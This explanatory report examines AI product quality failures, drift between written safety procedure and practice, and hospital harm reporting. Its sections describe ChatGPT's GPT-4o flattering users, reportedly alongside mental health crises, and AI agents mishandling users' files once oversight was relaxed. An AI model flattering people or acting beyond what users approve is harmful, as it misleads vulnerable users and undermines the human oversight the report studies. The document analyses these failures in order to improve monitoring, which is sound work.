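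The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and everyday use by staff. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One was a message-queuing experiment that ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the version that customers had. They took more than a week to confirm the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

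Anthropic made the third change on 16 April, adding a line to the system prompt that told Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Weeks of internal testing had found no decline. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They removed the line on 20 April. A 3% drop on one evaluation among many could be luck, though the same drop on two models makes that less likely. Losses on some tasks could also have been much bigger than the average.

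One user, Stella Laurenzo, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 actions by the model, and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing files straight away. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, the symptoms she reported closely match the causes Anthropic later gave, although the postmortem does not confirm every claim. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, disputed part of a user's detailed diagnosis, saying that one suspected change only hid Claude's reasoning from the screen and did not reduce it. A user can describe a symptom accurately but be wrong about its cause, and a company that rebuts the mistaken explanation may stop looking for the actual cause.

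Users also lose trust when a company is slow to confirm a problem. Fortune (2026) reported that some heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions and that others felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints.

Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers have. It has promised to run broad evaluations on every change to the system prompt and to roll out more slowly any change that might make Claude less capable. It also tested whether an AI code reviewer could have caught the deletion bug. Opus 4.7 found it when given all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

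OpenAI concluded from GPT-4o that testers' judgement deserves more weight against the metrics. The Claude Code case complicates that lesson, because Anthropic's employees used Claude Code constantly and missed the bug. They missed it because many of them were using a different version from the faulty one.

### Complaints with little or nothing behind them

Users often complain that a model's quality has dropped. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison (2025) called an earlier notice about Anthropic's August bugs notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. This time the problem was real, and it affected some Opus 4.1 requests for 56.5 hours.

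In 2023 many users became convinced that GPT-4 was getting worse, and a paper by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou seemed to confirm it. One of its tests asked two versions of the model whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and the newer version did far worse. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* points out that all 500 numbers were prime. It reports that on 500 numbers that were not prime, the older version still nearly always guessed "prime" and the newer one nearly always guessed "not prime", so neither was really doing the calculation. Sceptics tended to explain the users' complaints by saying that people notice more of a chatbot's limits the more they use it. But the article adds that a change in behaviour can break a user's workflow even if the model is no less capable, so some of those users may have been describing a real loss.

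Users also complained in waves during 2024 that Claude had gotten worse. In April, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software, in a statement that Willison reproduces. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* describes a later wave that year, when Anthropic's Alex Albert said that an investigation had found no widespread problem and that the company had changed neither the model nor the system that runs it.

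Those denials may well have been correct, but they carry less weight because Anthropic's evaluations later missed three real bugs in 2025. An unchanged model file is also only partly reassuring, because the 2025 faults were in the software and settings around it.

OpenAI's investigation of Codex, its rival to Claude Code, partly confirmed users' complaints. Public complaints had grown since September 2025, although the company saw no immediate sign of trouble in its main product metrics or its own use. It assigned a group of engineers to investigate full-time for a week. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported several small faults, but no single large one that would explain a steady decline. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Long sessions suffered when the program repeatedly summarised the conversation to save space. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence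 had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. People were also using Codex in more complicated ways than before, which could make it seem worse even without a fault.

A company can't stop work for every angry thread, but it is worth having several engineers spend a week finding out what kind of complaints it is facing.

### Which reports led to fixes, and which harms they favour

The faults lasted for very different lengths of time. In this table, each duration runs until the company began to roll out its fix. For the compiler bug, it runs until the company's last rollback on a model known or thought to be affected before 13 September.

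| Fault | Began | Fix | Days | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | 24 April 2025 | 28 April | 4 | Absurd praise |
| Claude misrouting | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 | Worse answers, for some people |
| Claude stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 | Thai or Chinese text, broken code |
| Claude compiler bug | 25–26 August 2025 | 12 September | 17–18 | Erratic quality |
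| Claude Code effort setting | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 | A less intelligent assistant |
| Claude Code lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | Forgetting, repetition |
| Claude Code word limit | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | Poorer code |

Two faults that anybody could recognise from a single screenshot were fixed quickly. The word limit was removed just as quickly, but engineers were already looking for problems when they introduced it. The effort setting lasted longest because Anthropic, which knew exactly what it had changed, took time to decide that users were right to object.

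Complaints appeared quickly on social media and put pressure on the companies, but they were little help in finding causes. The posts were also not independent observations, because users influence one another. Someone who has read that Claude has got worse may blame a fault for a bad answer they would have ignored the week before.

Reports sent through feedback commands inside the product drew less press coverage but provided better evidence. Anthropic says that people who used its command, or who posted specific, reproducible examples online, ultimately allowed it to find the Claude Code faults. At the start of its investigation, OpenAI upgraded the equivalent command in Codex so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had handled it. Anthropic had lacked this link between complaints and machines in August. OpenAI's engineers were soon sorting through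 more than 100 issues a day. Dai and colleagues' proposal to pool individual reports formally would extend the same idea beyond a company's own staff.

Another advantage of a reproducible public example is that outsiders can check it. Such examples work best for short exchanges with no private information, and poorly for intermittent faults or conversations that have run for months.

All these channels are better at catching harms that users can see soon after they happen. Programmers are unusually well placed to notice faults, since they can see whether code runs and many know how to analyse a log, but even they can miss faults once they automate their work. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ warned that in an automated process, a drop in quality may go unnoticed until "3 tasks downstream". If a doctor had used Claude to summarise a patient's medical record on 31 August and the request had been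 misrouted, the patient would have had no reason to suspect Claude.

The complaint-rate example also assumed that bad replies attract more complaints than good ones, but flattering replies can attract fewer. If flattering replies draw complaints only 0.5% of the time and replace all the normal ones, the complaint rate halves and the product appears to have improved.

In March, before the April launch, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a rush of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Altman asked colleagues to look into the messages. The company's chief strategy officer says they alerted it to a new kind of behaviour. But the senders were delighted, and OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material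 at the time, not psychological distress.

The April rollback did not remove the problem either, because it restored a version from late March that was also too flattering. Altman acknowledged this when he criticised "the last couple of" updates. The New York Times (Hill and Valentino-DeVries) found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from this count how many of the crises flattery caused, or which version each person was using. In August OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend.

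## How daily practice drifts from written procedure

Teams can gradually become less strict about a promise like Anthropic's to evaluate every change to Claude Code's system prompt. A busy team might follow the rule for a year, then skip the slowest test for a one-word edit, and later for a whole new paragraph. If nothing goes wrong, the shorter routine becomes normal, and the dashboard still shows that an evaluation ran before every launch.

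That example is hypothetical, but researchers in resilience engineering, the study of how organisations stay safe under changing conditions, have traced the same process in shipping, aviation and the military. Erik Hollnagel, a founder of the field, distinguishes between work as imagined, which is what managers and procedures suppose happens, and work as done, which is what people actually do. A dashboard designed from the written procedure will count the imagined steps, whether or not they still protect anyone.

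### Why work moves towards danger

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes daily work as movement within three limits: cost, workload and safety. Crossing the cost limit puts an organisation out of business, crossing the workload limit leaves its staff unable to cope, and crossing the safety limit risks an accident. People keep varying how they do their jobs within these limits, which the paper compares to the random motion of gas molecules. But managers press for lower costs and staff look for ways to reduce effort, so work moves towards the safety limit over time.

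People soon know when a budget overruns or a shift becomes unbearable, but they find it much harder to tell how close they are to an accident. A hazardous operation usually has several defences, so if one lapses, the others hold and nothing visible happens. The risk of a shortcut also depends on which shortcuts people in other departments have already taken. Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, different people had made separate decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, docking and crew schedules, mostly to save money or time. None of them could see how their decisions combined to leave the ship one mistake away from capsizing.

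Rasmussen doubts two common remedies, wider safety margins and safety campaigns. People tend to use up a wider margin by working closer to the limit, and a campaign helps only while it continually counteracts the pressures of cost and workload. He prefers to make the limits visible to the people who work near them. By that standard, a dashboard should show how much margin remains, which a count of completed steps can't show.

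### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, and the crew of an AWACS, a radar plane, was responsible for tracking both flights. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook explains the accident with an idea he calls practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

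The United States and its allies had closed the area to Iraqi aircraft and had several safeguards against shooting at their own. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model of Accidents*, show how these had weakened:

1. Fighters were supposed to search the zone before any other allied aircraft entered. The helicopters flew so often to a town just inside it that they had an official exception, but nobody told the fighter pilots.
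2. One controller on the radar plane looked after aircraft on their way to the zone and was supposed to pass them to a colleague at the border. For helicopters, which usually stayed near the border, crews had dropped this handover, probably because it seemed a waste of effort.
3. The helicopters stayed on the radio frequency for flights outside the zone. The operation's commander had heard this described as a safety measure, because they lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. The F-15 pilots' instructions didn't tell them to switch to a mode the helicopters could use.
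4. The leader of an F-16 squadron had gone out of his way to get the helicopters' flight schedules. The F-15 squadron, which didn't normally fly as low as helicopters do, never received them.

On 14 April the helicopters flew deep into the zone. The controller who had kept responsibility for them thought they were near the border. Mountains hid them from radar, and their symbol vanished from the screens on the radar plane. The F-15 pilots had heard repeatedly that no friendly helicopters would be there. They twice reported an unknown contact, and nobody on the radar plane warned them that it might be friendly. Each pilot made a single pass, too fast and too far away to make out the markings. The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters, the other pilot did not say he was unsure, and both fired.

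By then the operation had gone more than three years without an accident. Its commander sometimes flew on the helicopters as a passenger and came away thinking the radar crews tracked them well. He also flew F-16s, saw the helicopter schedules at F-16 briefings and assumed every squadron had them. He had seen only the places where the arrangements worked, and no formal audit covered the rest.

Helicopter pilots complained in October 1993 that fighters kept locking radar onto their helicopters, and asked for radios that could reach the fighters. They got the radios only after the shootdown. Close calls also preceded the 2025 midair collision near Washington.

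Drift doesn't fully explain the shootdown. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's auditors, reports that officials described poor discipline among the F-15 pilots and an intense rivalry with F-16 pilots. A week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order to break off from an Iraqi aircraft. On the day itself, the two pilots failed to report the unidentified helicopters to the officer on the radar plane who had the authority to stop them. Leveson and colleagues also note that nobody had written a handover procedure for helicopters, so on that point the crews were filling a gap in the rules.

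GAO reports that commanders added helicopter flight times to the daily orders within 24 hours of the shootdown. They could have made this easy fix at any time in the previous three years.

### When the procedure moves as well

An organisation can also close the gap between practice and procedure by relaxing the procedure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a related process the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. NASA's engineers had repeatedly found that seals in the booster rockets were damaged in ways the design did not allow for. They accepted the damage more easily after each safe return, and eventually treated it as normal.

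Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, draws on Vaughan, Snook and Rasmussen to describe "drift into failure", in which ordinary people doing ordinary work slowly move towards the edge of safety. His main case is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after a screw assembly that moved part of the tail wore out. The manufacturer originally recommended greasing the assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval grew to 700 hours in 1985, 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991, 1,600 in 1994 and about 2,550 in 1996. Dekker stresses that each step was small and made sense at the time, though two were fairly large. The 1996 change also replaced flight hours with a calendar limit of eight months, which is a poor measure of use for a part that wears out by flying.

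Checks for wear also became less frequent, going from every 2,500 hours to about every 9,550. Technicians measured the play between the screw and its nut, but they did not have to keep the figures, so nobody could plot a trend. At its last check, in 1997, the aircraft that later crashed measured 0.040 inches, the allowable limit. A repeat check gave a lower figure, and the aircraft went back into service.

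Dekker says nobody broke a rule by extending the intervals between wear checks, and that the regulator agreed to the changes. A dashboard that compared maintenance with the current schedule could therefore have stayed green. It would also have relied on records of whether mechanics had greased the screw, not how well. They often did this at night, outdoors, from the basket of a lift, through panels with barely enough room for one hand. Investigators found no sign of adequate grease from the last scheduled session, and the screw may have gone more than 5,000 hours without any.

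Dekker attributes drift partly to unequal feedback. An airline sees at once how much money it saves by grounding an aircraft less often, but it can't see how much safety it has given up. Each uneventful flight then looks like proof that the last change was harmless. As a hypothetical example, if a shortcut raised the monthly chance of an accident from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the chance of going three years without an accident would fall only from 99.6% to about 96%. A clean record over those three years would therefore be weak evidence that the shortcut was safe.

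### Measuring drift against a fixed baseline

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) offers a way to calculate the loss before an accident. Denney and Pai start from a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using sensors and a neural network. If the aircraft strays too far from the centre line, a safeguard is supposed to disengage the network. In 32 tests before the system enters service, the safeguard works 24 times, so they put its reliability at 75%.

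The operator then lets aircraft stray further before the safeguard acts, in order to get more use out of the runway. Over the next ten runs, the safeguard fails four times by the original standard. Combining the tests with the new runs gives:

reliability = (24 + 6) ÷ (32 + 10) = 71%

Denney and Pai also raise their estimate of how often the runway markings are hidden, from 5% to 6.7%, because the safeguard had to act on those four occasions. The estimated chance of running off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, or 1.49 times the original. This is still in the "low" category, so a chart of risk categories would not change. If the operator also delays the emergency braking, the chance reaches 24 in 100,000, or 15 times the original. The system then exceeds its approved risk level, even though it may not have had an accident.

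These figures are illustrative, and ten runs are very few. Most of the 1.49 comes from the new estimate for hidden markings, because the weaker safeguard alone could raise the risk by only about 14%. Denney and Pai's more useful contribution is their rule that the metric must keep its original definition of failure after the operator relaxes the safeguard. Under a relaxed definition, some of the four failures might not have been counted.

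The same rule can help with alert thresholds. In an invented example, a classifier scores a chatbot's conversations for risk of self-harm, and staff are supposed to read every conversation above the threshold within a day.

| Month | Threshold | Alerts per day | Staff read | Dashboard: alerts read | Conversations above 0.5 read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.5 | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 80% |
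| March | 0.6 | 800 | 800 | 100% | 80% |
| September | 0.7 | 600 | 600 | 100% | 60% |

The change in March was probably sensible. Staff were already missing 200 conversations a day, and the change meant that the ones they missed had the lowest scores. By September some reviewers had left, and their manager raised the threshold again to match the smaller team. The dashboard shows 100% after both changes, and only the last column, which keeps January's threshold, shows the loss. If one in 50 of the 400 unread conversations involves someone in danger, the team now misses eight such conversations a day.

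### People who oversee AI

Human review of AI can drift without anyone changing a threshold. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The data cover 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. Reviewers approved the code in 27.9% of their earliest reviews and 42.4% of their latest. By their latest reviews, they also asked for changes half as often, and their comments on specific lines had fallen from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

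In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers had not become more lenient with everyone. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving of AI-written code and 28% became less so.

Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the year. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the code would still inspect it as closely, so the drop in comments points to habit. This is weak evidence, because careful reviewers would also comment less on better code. Approval rose much more with a reviewer's experience than with the date, which is stronger evidence for habit. If better agents were the whole explanation, approval should have depended more on the date.

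The study also found that the median time between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The code was probably just waiting longer in a queue, but a manager could mistake the increase for more careful review.

Some users stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, part of the problem was that prompts showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. The reports show why a log of approvals is poor evidence of human control, but they can't be used to estimate how risky automatic approval is, because they include only cases where something went wrong. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control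 by making people responsible for harm that they have no real power to prevent.

Overseers may also do a different job from the one a procedure describes. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants who were supposed to oversee an AI that graded tests tended to regrade the tests themselves. Some preferred to check easy, enjoyable tests. A dashboard that counted checked tests would count an easy one the same as a borderline fail, where an error matters most to the student.

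When a tool doesn't suit the work, staff often compensate for it. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) cites research on "patchwork", the extra human labour that fills the gap between what an AI system is supposed to do and what it does. If nurses rewrite an AI's notes before filing them, for example, a count of filed notes makes the tool look successful, but the arrangement fails on a busy night when they don't have time to rewrite them.

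Drift can also lead people to rely on AI less. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, found no evidence that judges rely too heavily on automated advice. It cites a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which automated recommendations had less influence over time. If a court instructs its judges to weigh those recommendations, their practice has moved away from procedure in the opposite direction from the code reviewers'.

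### Hindsight and useful shortcuts

After an accident, people can easily arrange the years before it into a story of drift. Dekker accepts that failings which look obvious afterwards were hard to see from inside the organisation. Rasmussen adds that investigators can nearly always find someone who broke a formal rule, because people break such rules all the time. Investigators also seldom study organisations that relaxed their rules and had no accident, so cases like Flight 261 can't show how often drift ends in disaster, or how many airlines safely extended a maintenance interval.

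People can measure a change in practice when it happens, even if they may need hindsight to judge that it was dangerous. In 1996 anyone with the paperwork could have compared the new interval of 2,550 hours with the original 300. That alone would not have shown that the new interval was unsafe, since manufacturers' first recommendations can be cautious, but the discarded wear measurements could have settled the question. Yu and colleagues likewise measured a change in reviewers' behaviour without waiting for an accident, although they can't say whether it did any harm.

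A second difficulty is that many departures from procedure are improvements. Rasmussen observes that the people who write rules can't foresee every situation, and that civil servants who want to strike sometimes do so by following the rules exactly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a possible example, Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users of AI agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Someone who watches for trouble and steps in may well be a better overseer than someone who approves 300 actions one by one.

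An organisation that punished every departure from procedure would lose these improvements and teach staff to hide any others. It would do better to treat each departure as a proposed change to the system, find out who else relied on the old practice, and check the results against the original standard. The helicopters' exemption from waiting for the fighter sweep might have been safe if someone had told the fighter pilots about it.

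### What to watch for

Waiting for incidents is a poor way to detect drift. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that AI agents can overwhelm their human overseers long before any specific failure gets through. Several signs can appear earlier:

- **Exceptions that become permanent.** An organisation can track how many waivers are in force, how old they are, and whether everyone they affect knows about them.
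- **Distance from the original standard.** A dashboard can show today's threshold or interval beside the first one. Denney and Pai suggest plotting the ratio of current to approved risk over time, since a steady rise can reveal drift while the risk category stays the same.
- **Changes in how reviewers decide.** Yu and colleagues recommend a second look at long runs of approvals from one person. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking how acceptance rates shift as people tire, and whether the agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim at the same time.
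- **Repeated complaints from staff.** The helicopter pilots' objection to radar locks is an example. Dekker cautions that people rarely report what they regard as normal, and the mechanic who wore a head lamp to grease the screw in the dark had no particular reason to report it.

A rising approval rate is ambiguous on its own, because the AI may have improved. Yu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers their approval trend alongside defects found later. If approvals rise and defects don't, the extra trust is probably deserved. This works well for software, where bugs tend to surface, but badly for areas like benefit claims, where a person wrongly refused may never appeal.

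A more direct test is to plant known errors among the cases. A reviewer who catches 45 of 50 in January and only 30 of 50 equally difficult ones in June has become less careful, even if the AI has improved. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and reviewers must not be able to tell they are tests. If reviewers miss too many, the organisation can rotate people between tasks, as both papers on human reviewers recommend, or give them fewer cases. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also advises against letting anyone grant an approval they benefit from.

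## How much harm hospital incident reporting captures

An employee who sees harm can report it even when no metric covers it. Voluntary incident reporting systems let people report errors, harms and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) without requiring them to. Hospitals are the best place to measure how much harm such a system captures, because they keep detailed medical records. A reviewer can search the records for harm, then ask the hospital whether anybody reported it.

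The Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS OIG) has done this twice, first for Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008 and then for those who left in October 2018.

### Searching the records first

HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) describes how the second search worked. The first was very similar.

1. The inspectors drew a random sample of 800 from about 1.08 million patients. They dropped 30, because the hospital was under investigation or could not supply complete records.
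2. Nurses screened the remaining 770 patients' 834 admissions for "triggers", clues such as a note about a fall. If a nurse found nothing, a second reviewer checked the record again. Patients who returned to hospital within 30 days went to the next stage automatically.
3. Physicians read the complete records of 393 admissions. They decided whether medical care had harmed the patient, how badly, and whether better care would have prevented it.
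4. The inspectors then asked each hospital whether its own systems had captured the event and, if not, why.

The physicians found 299 harm events, and a quarter of the patients had suffered at least one. Their definition of harm was broad. For example, they counted it as temporary harm when a diabetic patient became dizzy after a high dose of insulin and staff treated the patient with orange juice and glucose tablets. They also included harm that good care could not have prevented, which made up 56% of the events.

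Record review also misses harm that nobody wrote down, so a capture rate from these studies is the share of recorded harm that staff reported. If staff also failed to report most of the unrecorded harm, they reported an even smaller share of all harm.

### One event in seven

The first study, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), used 302 harmful events that physicians had found among 780 patients. The inspectors wrote to the 195 hospitals involved, and 189 gave answers covering 293 of the events. All 189 had an incident reporting system, but staff had reported 40 of those 293 events, or 14% (margin of error 10% to 18%). The true figure could be somewhat higher, because the inspectors asked roughly two years after the events and some hospitals may have lost or withheld reports.

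Staff were no better at reporting serious harm. They reported 2 of the 18 events that ended in permanent disability or death. The unreported deaths included one from septic shock and four from bleeding after treatment with blood thinners.

The type of event made much more difference. Staff reported all five falls that caused an injury, but only one of 17 events involving catheters and none of the 24 cases in which a patient received too much intravenous fluid. If each of those 24 cases had a 14% chance of being reported, there would be about a 3% chance that none were. Fluid overload is the most extreme of several dozen categories, so luck may have played some part, but incident reporting seems to miss this kind of harm. A fall happens at a particular moment and hospitals train staff to report it, whereas fluid builds up over hours. Some administrators worried that their hospitals were spending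 too much on preventing falls and too little on harms that develop slowly, such as blood clots.

Information also got lost after staff reported an event. Eleven of the 40 reports went into departmental systems, such as infection logs, that the hospital's central safety staff could not see directly. In one case, a nurse recorded a pressure ulcer in a wound log, and the safety staff learned of it from a month-end summary. Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 events and changed a policy or practice after five.

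### Did hospitals improve?

In its second study, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, HHS OIG found that hospitals had failed to capture 49% of events, compared with 86% in the first study. The two percentages are not directly comparable, though Maxwell (2025) may be right to say in a companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, that the change "suggests improvement".

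Hospitals answered for 266 of the 299 events. They had captured 94 of these, or 35%, and had not captured 49%. Inspectors could not tell whether the remaining 16% had been captured, so the captured share rose from 14% to somewhere between 35% and 51%. The hospitals answered in 2023, five years after the patients had gone home, so missing paperwork may explain some of the uncertainty.

The two studies also counted different things. Inspectors in the first asked whether an incident reporting system had captured the event, while those in the second accepted "incident reporting or other surveillance systems". Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%.

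The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. Some of the 40 reports in the first study began with routine screening, and in 2022 HHS OIG described the old 14% as covering "other internal surveillance systems" too. But more than half of the administrators interviewed for the first study said their hospitals also reviewed medical records to find harm, and an event found that way would not normally have counted unless someone had entered it in a reporting system. Hospitals probably know about more of the harm to their patients than they did in 2008, but the figures don't show that nurses and doctors report more of it.

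| | First study (2012) | Second study (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients left hospital in | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Patients reviewed | 780 | 770 |
| Harm events found | 302 | 299 |
| Events hospitals answered for | 293 (97%) | 266 (89%) |
| Systems that counted | Incident reporting, general or departmental | Incident reporting and other surveillance |
| Captured | 14% | 35% |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
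| Unclear | None | 16% |
| Investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of 48 |
| Led to a change | 5 of 40 | 11 of 48 |

In the second study, the inspectors had enough information about the follow-up for only 48 of the 94 captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of those and made improvements after 11, such as training staff or monitoring patients more closely. They investigated a smaller share of events than in the first study but made changes after a larger share. With so few events and somewhat different definitions of a change, this is weak evidence of a trend.

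Hospitals reported even fewer events to anyone outside. Maxwell counts 15 captured events that federal or state rules required hospitals to report, of which they had reported five. In one of the others, a patient died after waiting five days for surgery on dying intestinal tissue, and the hospital could not confirm whether it had told the state. The inspectors counted "don't know" as unreported, so the true number may be slightly higher than five. A state official who relied on these reports would still have seen only a small fraction of the harm recorded in the hospitals' own systems, and those systems had missed at least half of all harm.

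### Why staff do not report

Most of the missing reports come from disagreement about what counts as harm. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* lists the reasons hospitals gave in the second study. For 46% of the missed events, staff did not think the patient had been harmed, usually because they saw a known complication or side effect. Another 20% were hard to distinguish from the patient's illness, and for 16% reporting was not standard practice. Hospitals admitted they should have captured 8%. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, several hospitals required a report only after serious injury or death.

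The first study supports the same conclusion. Administrators thought that staff had probably not recognised 62% of all events as reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not. Reporting all of those would have raised the capture rate from 14% to only 38%.

A hospital can defend a narrow definition because reporting every expected side effect leaves nurses less time for patients and may overwhelm the safety office with events that nobody could have prevented. But physicians judged 43% of the events in the 2018 sample preventable, and a hospital that never counts a side effect can't tell whether it is becoming more common. Staff can also get used to frequent harm, much as NASA's engineers got used to damaged seals. In the first study, administrators said that staff had not reported 8% of all events because they happened so often.

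When staff failed to report a type of event that they normally reported, administrators suspected a lack of time and thought some people had assumed a colleague would report it.

There is less evidence that fear keeps staff from reporting. HIT Consultant quotes a 2026 warning from Dheerendra Kommala, chief medical officer of the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, that hospitals can overlook early signs of risk when clinicians don't feel safe raising concerns. In Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events*, Mark Graban, a consultant who writes about hospital management, argues that futility explains more than fear does, because staff stop reporting when reports lead to no investigation or change. He interprets the second study as evidence of this, and the low rate of follow-up is consistent with his view. But the inspectors questioned hospitals and administrators, and managers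 are unlikely to know when a nurse stayed quiet because she was afraid of them.

A hospital can reduce fear of reporting by protecting staff who report, and the sense that reporting is futile by telling them what it did with their reports. Neither would help much with the largest group of missed events, which staff don't report because they don't think the patient was harmed. To address this, HHS OIG recommended a list of reportable events in 2012 and common federal definitions of harm in 2025. Federal agencies had not yet carried out the 2025 recommendation when HHS OIG last updated its tracker.

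### What patients know

Patients and staff see different parts of the same event. The diabetic patient felt dizzy, while the staff saw a low glucose reading that they knew how to treat. Patients also know what happens after they go home. Administrators in the first study attributed 5% of all the events to symptoms that appeared only after discharge, and said a hospital was unlikely to record these events unless the patient came back and someone linked the symptoms to the earlier stay.

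Hospitals made little use of this knowledge. In the first study, 40 of the 189 hospitals had a system for tracking patients' complaints. Some hospitals let patients and families file incident reports, but staff filed all 40 reports in the sample, and nurses filed 31 of those. A patient's complaint led to the discovery of only one event, by prompting a chart review.

Asking patients would also have limits. TechTarget reports that in the second study, hospitals had told patients about only about a third of the harm events. A patient who doesn't know that a drug caused last night's confusion can describe the confusion but can't report it as a medication error. Interviewers would do better to ask patients what happened and how they felt than whether the hospital had made a mistake.

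Reports from patients can also be hard to investigate. DarioHealth sells a home blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app, and users report problems to the company. In one case, the company said the user had refused to help it troubleshoot. In another, it tried repeatedly to reach the user and got no answer. Both reports entered a federal database that researchers have since used to look for harm from AI.

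### AI in hospital safety reports

Pennsylvania hospitals report incidents to a state system that received more than 300,000 reports in 2024, according to Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*. The Patient Safety Authority, which runs the system, searched for events involving AI and described a limited sample in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025). Very few of these reports named AI as a cause. Most described cases where AI had helped, for example by spotting something on a scan that a person had missed. The exceptions included misread images and a new monitoring program that sent staff so many notifications that they were reportedly late to notice an urgent finding.

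This might mean that hospital AI rarely causes harm, but the search could not show that because it only found reports that mentioned "AI" or the name of a product. Staff often don't know that a device contains AI. A doctor may also follow a bad recommendation and discover the mistake much later, or never. The agency now asks staff to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description, along with the name of the software.

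Some hospitals are adding a checkbox to incident reports so that staff can flag AI involvement. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) describes one at Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms and is also bringing in clinical reviewers who understand AI. MedStar Health already has a similar option. Raj Ratwani, who directs its human factors research centre, calls it "a weak solution" because staff may blame an AI error on something else. He also cites simulations in which doctors used AI drafts to answer patients' messages. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the doctors missed it and so could not have reported it.

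The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a national database of problems with medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, while patients and health professionals may report voluntarily. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to devices that use AI. Two products accounted for 594 reports: DarioHealth's glucose monitor and a laboratory machine that identifies microbes. Babic and colleagues caution that these products may not be worse than others, because their makers may be more careful about reporting and the database does not record how often people use each device.

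The reports also lack detail. All 943 omitted the event's location, and 32% omitted the date, compared with 22% for medical devices in general. The form sorts events into malfunction, injury and death. Only two reports were classed as deaths, and in both, the caller or the report indicated that the device was not to blame.

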